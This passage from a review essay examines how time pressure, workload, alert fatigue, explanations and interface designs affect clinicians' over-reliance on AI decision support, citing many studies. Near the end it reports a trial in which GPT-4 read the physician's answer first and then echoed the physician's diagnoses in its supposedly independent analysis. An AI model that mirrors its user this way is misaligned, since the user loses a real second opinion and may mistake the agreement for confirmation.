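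*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested both orders. Members of the public chose medicines for sick aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of rules that differed for each alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, one that worked but wasn't the best 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of flawed recommendations that participants matched.

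In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each, some with on-screen timers and some without. The timers showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could take longer. Participants scored 1 for accuracy if they chose the best medicine and 0.5 if they chose the second-best.

| When the advice appeared | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer |
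|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| With the puzzle | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| After a first answer | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Time pressure significantly increased over-reliance when participants saw the advice together with the puzzle. The researchers describe the increase as marginal when participants saw the advice after giving a first answer. This is the clearest evidence that time pressure can increase acceptance of flawed advice, but it doesn't show that participants abandoned correct answers. Half of the flawed recommendations were for a medicine that worked, and participants under time pressure might have chosen it without the advice, since their accuracy without AI fell sharply.

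As in the pathology experiment, AI helped maintain accuracy. The timers lowered accuracy by 0.15 without AI and only 0.03 with it, even though over-reliance rose. Among AI users, those who saw the advice with the puzzle saved the most time, taking 41 seconds per puzzle under the timers instead of 76.

The effect of seeing advice first varies widely between people. In an exploratory analysis of participants who received advice in varying orders under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found that those who over-relied most were 55% accurate on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% accurate when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well on hard puzzles in either order, and were faster when the advice came first. Making everyone answer first would therefore slow down people who don't need protection from over-reliance.

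The pathology experiment fits the explanation based on order reasonably well. The pathologists had given their first answers two weeks earlier and probably didn't remember most of them. In the second round, the AI's figure was on the screen while they looked at the image, so they could have started from it. In a hospital that asks clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the advice, time pressure might have the opposite effect, leading them to ignore useful corrections because they have no time to consider them.

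Using automation is also different from over-relying on it. In a missile-planning experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people used the automation more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies didn't change significantly. Designers would want people to ask for help more often when time is short, and doing so isn't evidence that they accept more wrong advice.

### Countdowns and worklists

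Few clinicians work against a 10-second timer. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of specimens they have to assess, and that participants might react differently to that kind of pressure.

The main difference between a countdown and a worklist is that a worklist lets clinicians decide how to divide their time among cases. Suppose a pathologist has 200 seconds for 20 images, of which 15 are easy and five are difficult. A countdown gives each image 10 seconds. With a worklist, the pathologist can spend six seconds on each easy image and 22 on each difficult one. In the checking rule, a countdown prevents any check that takes longer than the limit, while a worklist raises c, the cost of checking, because extra time on one case has to come from another. A countdown may therefore exaggerate the harm that time pressure does on difficult cases.

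This advantage depends on recognizing which cases are difficult. A plausible but wrong suggestion can make a difficult image look easy, and the pathologist will then move on after six seconds. A worklist also takes hours to finish, so fatigue may add to the pressure.

People may also get used to working fast. Swaroop and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After a timed block, participants kept working quickly even without a timer. Over-reliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them. The difference wasn't significant, possibly because the habit carried over. If clinicians behave the same way, a rushed morning could affect how they check advice on a quiet afternoon. Such carryover would also make experiments that switch the same people between conditions, as the pathology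 experiment did, less likely to detect an effect.

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to a real worklist. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 32 physicians in anaesthesia and intensive care in Vienna had four hours to assess the paper records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival, saw a computed estimate, looked at the record again and gave a final estimate. They then decided whether to admit the patient to intensive care or provide palliative care. The researchers told the physicians that the computed estimates came from the latest machine learning technology, but the formula used to produce them was based on the 4C score, an existing points score for COVID-19 patients.

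The median weight of advice was 0.33. In 30% of cases the physicians didn't change their estimate, and in the rest they typically moved it halfway towards the system's. Whether the system explained its estimate made no significant difference. The median time per patient fell by almost a quarter, from 198 seconds for the first to 152 seconds for the last, but weight of advice didn't change significantly over the session, so the physicians were apparently no more influenced by the advice when they worked faster.

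This is only weak evidence that working through a long list leaves reliance unchanged. The physicians may have got faster with practice, and the four-hour deadline wasn't tight. It allowed just over four minutes per patient, and the median physician finished with an hour to spare. The study also had no group without a time limit. Physicians saw the advice after making a first estimate, and a shortage of time seems least likely to increase reliance in that order. The analysis didn't separate good advice from bad, so it measures influence rather than over-reliance.

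A better test would randomly give clinicians two or four hours for the same list of cases, include some wrong advice, and record how long they spend on each case. It could show whether clinicians under pressure skip checks on every case or save their time for the cases that need it.

### Emergencies

In an emergency, the time available for a decision depends on the patient's condition. Mastrianni and colleagues tested decision support for treating injured children with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six US health organizations. In 12 timed cases, participants decided whether a patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked either without AI support, with a simulated AI's summary of the important information, or with the summary and a recommendation.

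Participants were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no help, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone didn't improve decisions significantly, but its results also didn't differ significantly from those with the summary and recommendation. Neither kind of help slowed decisions. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed an opinion, so they could use it to check their own decision. Every case had a time limit, so the experiment shows that recommendations can help clinicians under time pressure, but not whether that pressure made them accept more wrong recommendations.

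Sometimes users have no time to check a system's advice. *To explain or not to explain* discusses software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only follow it or ignore it. The software is better than dispatchers at detecting cardiac arrests, so the paper suggests that patients might do better if dispatchers had no part in the decision. Following every alert would produce some commission errors, but that may be better than having dispatchers reject alerts without being able to tell which are wrong.

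Decision support can also lead clinicians to check more in an emergency. In the 2025 study *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues had 14 teams, each with one anaesthesiologist and one nurse, treat a simulated patient during an operation in a German hospital's simulation centre. The patient developed malignant hyperthermia, a rare and life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetics. Seven teams, chosen at random, could use Cassandra, a prototype that displayed the symptoms of any diagnosis they entered along with six alternatives. A researcher in another room updated the display by hand, so the study didn't test an AI model.

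Teams with Cassandra worked through the symptoms more systematically and considered more alternatives. All of them ordered a blood gas analysis, which helps confirm the diagnosis, while some of the other teams didn't. Teams with Cassandra took an average of 545 seconds to reach a final diagnosis, and teams without it took 519. The difference wasn't significant, but with only seven teams in each group, the confidence interval runs from about four minutes faster with Cassandra to five minutes slower, so the study can't rule out that the extra checking slowed teams down.

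Cassandra gave no wrong advice, so the study can't measure over-reliance, but it does show that more checking isn't always better. Teams without Cassandra often suspected the right diagnosis early and quickly turned off the anaesthetic gas causing the reaction. Teams with Cassandra did this later because they concentrated on getting the diagnosis right first. They could have switched to another anaesthetic while still checking, at little risk to the patient if the suspicion was wrong.

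## Workload, task complexity and interruptions

A clinician may have plenty of time but no attention left for checking advice. Suppose a doctor on a quiet night shift has twenty minutes to admit one patient, who takes eleven medicines and has failing kidneys. To judge whether a new drug is safe, the doctor has to keep the kidney function, the doses and the possible interactions in mind at once. Working memory holds only a few items, and extra time doesn't increase that limit, though it does let the doctor write things down.

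Difficult cases increase a doctor's cognitive load. So does doing two tasks at once, such as watching a monitor while entering orders, because both need attention. An interruption can make a doctor lose track. For example, a doctor who has checked four of eleven medicines when a nurse asks about another patient may resume at the sixth and miss the fifth. Alerts add load because the doctor has to decide how to respond to each one, even when it is irrelevant. Fatigue reduces the attention a doctor has for the same amount of work.

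A brief by AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, links cognitive overload to errors and to default thinking in place of conscious analysis. Overload should therefore increase over-reliance among clinicians who accept the software's recommendations by default, but some clinicians close the message by default instead.

### Longer prescriptions and an interruption

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, which showed that students look up fewer drugs when they have alerts, also varied workload. Besides the six scenarios described earlier, each student completed three more short scenarios, each with an interruption. The short scenarios contained six pieces of information, including the three drugs to prescribe, and the long ones contained 17, including eight drugs. This raised the number of drug pairs that could interact from three to 28.

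The interruption was a new task that appeared while the student was viewing drug information. The student had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before going on.

| Scenario | Prescribed the dangerous drug, no alerts | Prescribed the dangerous drug, wrong alerts | Left out a safe drug after a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Short, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
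| Long | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

When the alerts were wrong, neither the longer scenarios nor the interruptions significantly changed either kind of error. Most of the small differences were opposite to what the load theory predicts.

This is the most direct clinical test of whether load increases over-reliance. It found no increase, but it could easily have missed one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in omission errors between long and short scenarios runs from 15 fewer per 100 to 7 more. The sample size was chosen to detect a difference of 25 percentage points between wrong alerts and no alerts, which is much larger than any plausible effect of load. Students also missed the danger in about four out of five short scenarios with wrong alerts, which left little room for load to increase errors.

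Lyell and colleagues suspect that the long scenarios weren't hard enough, because students without alerts made almost as many omission errors in the short ones. The students found the long scenarios significantly more demanding, but they had no time limit and spent a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds on a long scenario, compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds on a short one. They may have used the extra time to make up for the extra load, which a doctor with a full waiting room can't do.

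The interruption was also mild, because partly completed orders stayed on the screen and students could see where they had stopped. It may still have harmed prescribing when students had no alerts. The analysis of that condition excluded 36 students who never triggered the interruption. The remaining 84 made more omission errors than the full group, although they had presumably all looked something up and would be expected to make fewer. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

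In a second analysis of the experiment, published in *Human Factors* in 2018, Lyell and colleagues tested whether high cognitive load causes automation bias. Students who made omission errors reported a lower load than the others. This doesn't show that low load is dangerous, because the students weren't randomly assigned to feel more or less of it. A student who relies on the alerts instead of checking independently has less to think about, so the lower load may be a result of over-reliance.

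Eye movements suggest something similar. In the British mammography experiment in which readers missed more cancers after the AI had missed them, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. The readers had no second task, so the advice alone seems to have drawn their attention away.

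### Multitasking or difficult checks

Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators have generally thought that automation bias occurs only when people do several things at once. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* makes much the same claim about complacency.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, dispute this. They searched the literature from 1983 to 2015 and found 40 suitable studies, six of them in health care. For each task, they noted whether people were multitasking and rated how complex it was to verify the automation's output. They found automation bias in single tasks as well, typically when people were diagnosing rather than monitoring a system, and when the output was hard to verify.

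On this view, a pathologist with one slide and nothing else to do may over-rely on an AI system's cell count because confirming it means counting a thousand cells. A nurse watching four monitors may not over-rely on any of them if a glance at the patient is enough to check them. Multitasking would still matter, mainly because the difficulty of checking several things adds up. In the checking rule, a complex check takes more effort (a higher c) and is less likely to reveal the error (a lower d).

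The idea is plausible, but the review is weak evidence for it. The experiments it compares differed in many ways besides the difficulty of checking, and few reported whether errors were significantly more common than in a control condition.

Experiments that vary difficulty within one task have had mixed results. The prescribing experiment found no effect. In an experiment by Goddard and colleagues with general practitioners, harder cases lowered accuracy without decision support but didn't increase commission errors. But Bailey and Scerbo found in 2007 that people monitored an automated system less well when the display was more demanding. The easy display had gauges with the danger zones marked, while the hard one showed raw numbers and required people to remember the critical values for four types of reading. In the maze experiments, participants also over-relied on the AI more in medium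 mazes than in small ones when they saw only its suggestion.

The difference may come from what the researchers made harder. Each check was harder in Bailey and Scerbo's study and in the larger mazes. The long prescribing scenarios mostly added drugs to check, while looking up each one took the same few clicks. Students opened the entry for the dangerous drug about as often in long scenarios as in short ones, but they spent a smaller share of their time on the reference (19.5% compared with 33.6%). Multiplying these shares by the median times gives roughly a minute in both cases, so students seem to have been willing to spend about that long on the reference however many drugs there were.

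### Alert fatigue

Too many alerts can make clinicians ignore advice. Studies of prescribing systems have found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out the useful alerts. The other is desensitization, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

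Researchers analyzed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians' software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

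Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, a relative decrease that would take a clinician's acceptance rate from 19.4% to about 14%. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% relative drop in acceptance.

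The results gave little support to desensitization. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in later in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. But an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

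Some of the 30% drop may be due to limited time rather than alert fatigue. Clinicians received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit. If they have time to act on only a fixed number, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 lowers the acceptance rate by 24%.

Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year were no less likely to accept alerts, so the researchers reported no evidence that workload itself had an effect. But yearly totals don't measure how busy a clinician was in any given hour. A part-time doctor with a packed clinic could have a lower total than a full-time doctor with a quiet one. The records also contained no data on interruptions or time pressure.

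The records also don't show how many of the ignored alerts were right. Many overrides are appropriate because the clinician has information that the software lacks. In a smaller review of patients' charts, which Ancker and colleagues also cite, experts judged whether clinicians were right to override warnings about interactions with the blood thinner warfarin. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. This is better evidence than the records that too many alerts make clinicians reject good advice.

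Alarms from patient monitors cause similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices and found mostly negative effects in 30 of them. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled the alarms.

### Why load can increase or reduce reliance

In the prescribing experiment, students obeyed a false alert in 64% of scenarios. The New York clinicians rejected more than 99% of their drug alerts, whether correct or not. What each group expected from the alerts probably explains this difference more than workload does. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate, though occasionally wrong. The clinicians received about a thousand drug alerts a year, many of which they had seen before.

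People with little attention to spare probably fall back on the easiest response that has usually worked. They would therefore accept advice from software that is nearly always right and close warnings from software whose warnings are mostly irrelevant. If an alert takes ten seconds to read and one in 100 matters, a doctor has to read alerts for nearly 17 minutes, on average, to find one that matters, compared with less than two minutes if one in ten matters.

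A doctor can dismiss every warning that appears, including correct ones, and still assume that a drug without a warning is safe. This assumption leads to omission errors, which studies will miss if they count only how often clinicians accept alerts.

Screen design may matter too. If accepting advice takes one click and rejecting it requires a typed reason, a heavier workload should push clinicians towards accepting. The New York records can't be used to test this because all the clinicians used the same system.

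Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, likewise argue that saving effort can lead clinicians to rely on software too much, while prolonged overload can lead them to avoid it. Their argument is theoretical, and the evidence for avoidance is mostly about attitudes. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a study by Choudhury and colleagues in which a higher workload reduced clinicians' intention to use an AI calculator that advises on blood use. This finding does not show that busy clinicians reject correct advice when they use such a tool.

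### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Some newer tools give advice while the doctor is still talking to the patient, which makes reading the advice a second task. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one of these, the Medsys AI-Clinical Assistant, in April and May 2025. The assistant listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. It runs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have surpassed. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

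Thirteen family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, which were also powered by GPT-4o. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly assigned 140 consultations to have the assistant and 120 to have no help. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. The adjusted share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis was 74.6% with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a significant difference.

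To measure over-reliance, the researchers also ran the assistant during unassisted consultations, with its suggestions hidden from the doctor. This shows how often doctors independently make the same mistake as the software.

| When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it |
|---|---|
| Doctor could see it | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Doctor could not see it | 19 of 47 (40.4%) |

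Doctors who saw the wrong suggestion agreed with it 57% of the time, which a simple count would treat as over-reliance, but doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis 40% of the time without seeing it. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), which is compatible with either no over-reliance or a large amount. The result deserves some weight because few studies include this kind of control.

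The experiment provides little evidence about workload because every doctor with the assistant had to divide their attention between the patient and the screen, and no group saw the suggestions after the conversation had ended. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, so the doctors did not use it to save time.

Cusacovich and colleagues also recorded how many consultations each doctor had completed in the previous two hours. The assistant seemed to improve accuracy less after a busier two hours, but the result wasn't significant (P = 0.08). Even a significant result wouldn't have shown whether busy doctors were ignoring good suggestions or accepting bad ones. The researchers didn't analyze whether over-reliance changed with workload.

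The assistant appeared to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 points, and to reduce accuracy by 8 points in the easiest quarter. The method partly produces this pattern, because the researchers classed a case as hard if doctors without the assistant had done badly on it. If those doctors were merely unlucky on a case, the assistant would look helpful there.

### Studies that only measure workload

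Researchers have more often measured workload as a result of using AI than varied it to see how it affects reliance. For example, the studies of AI documentation tools in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 systematic review, measured outcomes such as task load and burnout.

Lower workload ratings are hard to interpret because a questionnaire about effort doesn't measure how carefully clinicians checked the AI's advice. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The seven junior clinicians rated their workload significantly lower with AICare (45.7 out of 100) than without it (51.5). The paper suggests that the reduced workload frees clinicians to verify the AI's logic. The lower ratings could also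 mean that the clinicians verified less, as the students in the prescribing experiment who missed the dangerous drug may have done.

In interviews for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), some cancer professionals described colleagues who found it easier to click and move on than to verify a result. These accounts suggest how over-reliance might happen on a busy day, but they can't show how much more common it is on busy days than on quiet ones.

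Of these clinical studies, only Lyell's and Goddard's both varied task difficulty and counted how often people followed wrong advice. Only Lyell's added interruptions. Neither study found that a harder task increased over-reliance.

### Fatigue and reading volume

The 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch a decision support system's errors when the system is usually reliable and they are handling several tasks at once at the end of a shift. The paper presents this as established but doesn't test it.

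Studies show that long or crowded shifts affect radiologists' work. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the rate of examinations increases the risk of omission errors by 25%, and reports that interruptions can come every 4 to 12 minutes. These figures concern radiologists' errors in general, not their response to AI advice. As with time pressure, more errors late in a shift wouldn't by themselves show more automation bias.

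Fatigue may also affect commission and omission errors differently. The Hospitalist reports a study of breast imaging in which radiologists called back more patients for further tests later in the day. If tired radiologists are reluctant to declare an image normal, they may accept more of an AI system's false alarms. They might also be less willing to trust the software when it marks nothing, and so would catch some cancers it missed.

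## How the three conditions combine

Suppose an intensive care nurse gets an alert that a patient is likely to deteriorate. The software lists the three factors that contributed most to its prediction, but this explanation doesn't help because the nurse has never learned to interpret such a list and another patient is waiting. Training alone might not help much either, since a nurse who knows how the software fails still needs an explanation to check and time to check it.

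The checking rule, q × d × L > c, leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, with q at 0.05 and L at 100, the clinician stopped checking when opacity halved d to 0.3, and also when time pressure doubled c to 4. If both happen, the value of a check (q × d × L) is 1.5, while c is 4. A good explanation restores d to 0.6 and raises the value of a check to 3, which is still less than 4. Giving the clinician more time instead lowers c to 2, but the value of a check is then only 1.5, so the clinician still doesn't check.

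Poor training adds to the problem by lowering the believed q to 0.02. The higher the stakes, the fewer of the three conditions the hospital then has to fix. If L is 100, checking is worthwhile only if the hospital fixes all three. If L is 200, fixing any two is enough, and if L is 400, fixing any one is enough. Real values wouldn't fit this pattern so neatly, but a single remedy should work best where an error would do the most harm.

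If this is right, a trial of explanations among rushed and untrained clinicians could find no benefit even though opacity contributes to automation bias. However, supporters of any failed remedy could use the same reasoning to blame a condition that remained. Fixing all three conditions may also not be enough. The students in the prescribing experiment had good conditions for checking but still rarely looked up the drug that the software had failed to flag, although they may have checked less because no real patient was at risk.

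### Experiments on two conditions at once

Few clinical experiments have varied two of the conditions together. One obstacle is the number of physicians required. The trial of training sketched earlier needed 236 physicians to detect a fall in accepted errors from 40% to 30%. If training had this effect only when the advice came with an explanation, researchers would need four groups and, by the same calculation, about 970 physicians.

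*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 20 radiologists and residents from seven Dutch hospitals. They assessed lung nodules on seven CT scans, first alone and then with the findings of a neural network. Beforehand, everyone took a tutorial on what the network could do and where it tended to fail, illustrated with three scans. Half of them also answered questions about it and got feedback. During the test, half saw only the network's findings and its confidence, while the others also saw each nodule's size, solidity, margins and location as an explanation.

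The tutorials improved the radiologists' understanding of the network, with average test scores rising from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11. But neither the type of tutorial nor the explanations significantly affected how often the radiologists revised their assessments. They changed their follow-up advice in 12 of 140 assessments, seven times from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

With five people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training makes explanations more useful. The explanations explained little about the network's predictions, because two expert radiologists had written the nodule descriptions by hand, without the network. Some participants noticed that nodules with similar descriptions got different predictions, and trust fell in the group with explanations. Ewals and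 colleagues accept that this loss of trust may have been appropriate. One would hope for roughly this response from informed users who have something to check, but the loss of trust did not measurably change their decisions.

The Vienna experiment with 59 critically ill patients combined explanations with a time limit. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without, which was not a significant difference. Laxar and colleagues suggest that the deadline left physicians too little time to question the advice, but most finished well before it. A simpler reason is that the explanation was a chart of real and fictional factors with randomly generated values, so nobody could have used it to tell good advice from bad. When asked later how much they had trusted each system, the physicians who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the one with the chart and 4 to the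 one without.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) combined explanations with a very short lesson on AI. In the second of their two mammography experiments, every radiologist could open heat maps and numerical details for each case. Some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls or both. The radiologists continued to follow wrong suggestions whichever video they had seen. This suggests that a brief warning may not teach people to use explanations critically, but a video is much less training than a course, and no group watched one without also having the explanations.

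Other evidence on how the conditions interact is only suggestive. When Wysocki and colleagues showed explanations with the advice from CORONET, participants took longer to disagree with the advice than to agree with it, so a deadline would mostly hinder people who use an explanation to challenge the software. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, senior clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticizing the AI's output, while juniors tended to use the tool to structure and speed up their own analysis. Extra time may therefore help only people who have the skill to check the output. But the study was small, and it didn't vary the time clinicians had.

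*SimClinician* (2025) varies explanations and time budgets in every combination, along with whether overriding the AI takes an extra click. However, it is a computer simulation, so the decisions follow from the programmers' assumptions about how people behave. Researchers can use it to help plan an experiment, but not as a substitute for one.

### Warnings about particular cases

A hospital that can't give clinicians more time or a more transparent tool could still show them which recommendations to check. With d at 0.3, L at 100 and c at 4, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 13%. A clinician who thinks every recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong will therefore check none. Suppose a warning light marks ten of every 100 recommendations, and three of those ten are wrong. The expected benefit of checking a marked recommendation is 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9. This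 exceeds c, so checking is worthwhile even though the clinician is still rushed and the tool is still opaque.

Qazi's group tested a warning of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw two cues with the recommendations. One stated ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, and the other was a traffic light with a confidence rating for each recommendation. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

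According to the trial's registry record, participants needed at least ten hours of training in using language models, so the cues helped physicians who had already been trained. If the cues helped only with the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. In the group's first trial, planted errors had lowered the average score by 14 points, which suggests that the cues could recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is loose because the two trials involved different models and physicians. The effects of the two cues also can't be separated, since each physician saw both or neither, and the reasoning score doesn't directly measure how many errors physicians accepted.

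The researchers set the light by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate its confidence in the recommendation, then averaging the ratings. One of these models had also written the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green at 100%.

This probably matters more in a clinic than it did in the trial. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so GPT-5.1 could rate them almost as it would rate someone else's mistakes. When it makes its own mistake, the gap in knowledge that produced the wrong answer may also make it confident in that answer. The other two models offer some protection, but only if they fail on different cases. If each of the three models overlooks one error in five, all three will overlook one error in 125 when their failures are unrelated, but one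 in five when they always fail on the same cases.

The threshold for red also has a weakness because it compares a confidence rating with an accuracy rate. If ChatGPT is right on 85% of the test questions and the models' confidence rating is 95% for advice that is right only 70% of the time, the light will be orange when it should be red.

Clinicians may also trust a green light too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. Participants who could see that the two assessments agreed were more likely to follow the advice, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement didn't change what participants did. A red light is a plainer warning than two conflicting assessments, so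 physicians may take more notice of it. But if green lights lead them to stop checking, the errors that all three models miss will reach patients. The designers kept a standard safety warning on the screen even when the light was green, but this warning seems unlikely to make much difference.

### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

Software can also hide a doubtful prediction and leave the decision to the clinician. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, as in the team's heat map experiment, and the clinicians decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed three patients without AI and then six with a model that used chest X-rays, laboratory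 results and vital signs. For three of the six, the model had made at least one potentially harmful prediction. About half of the clinicians saw these predictions, and the others saw a message that the model "defers to you".

| Decisions where the model was unreliable | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
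| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed nearly all the unnecessary treatment they had caused. But clinicians still missed treatment in significantly more patients than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues warn that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in this illness.

Hiding the predictions led to more missed treatments than having no AI at all, but about as many as showing the wrong predictions. A hospital that already uses such a model would therefore lose little by hiding the wrong predictions, if it could identify them. The researchers identified them from the patients' confirmed diagnoses, and also hid a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect filter. A real system could only use its own uncertainty to select which predictions to hide, so it would show some wrong ones and hide many more correct ones.

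Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This is one of the few signs that opacity and inexperience with AI worsen each other's effects, since the message gave no reason and users had to know how to interpret it. But the analysis was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Training half of a new group on what the message means would be a better test.

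### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking clinicians for their own answer before they see the tool's advice requires no explanation from the tool and no knowledge of how it fails. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts the automatic acceptance of advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in an influential 2021 experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes evidence that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in tasks with a single decision. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the most effective designs were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

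Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who can enter a required answer without thinking hard about it.

In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle study with members of the public, answering before seeing the AI's advice seemed to help most when time was short. Over-reliance was 15 percentage points lower with this design under a timer and 5 points lower without one. This is encouraging for busy clinics, but answering first also takes extra time.

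In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians a customized version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the model's analysis of a case before giving their own, and others gave their own first. In both groups, the model then compared and criticized the two analyses.

Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 82% and those who saw it first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. However, the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI's analysis first. That difference wasn't significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. With a 92-second difference,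 a doctor who used the system for 20 patients a day would need about half an hour more to answer first each time.

The AI advice in the trial contained no planted errors, and GPT-4 alone outscored both groups on average, so seeing its analysis early was mostly an advantage. With a worse model, physicians might do better by answering first. Those who answered first still sometimes changed their answers for the worse after consulting the AI. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

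Having the physician answer first also created a problem, because GPT-4 read the physician's answer before writing its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first and in 3% when the AI did. Everett and colleagues describe this as the AI anchoring on the clinician. The physician loses a second opinion and may mistake the AI's agreement for confirmation. Developers could prevent this by having the model analyze the case before it receives the physician's answer.

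### Routine care

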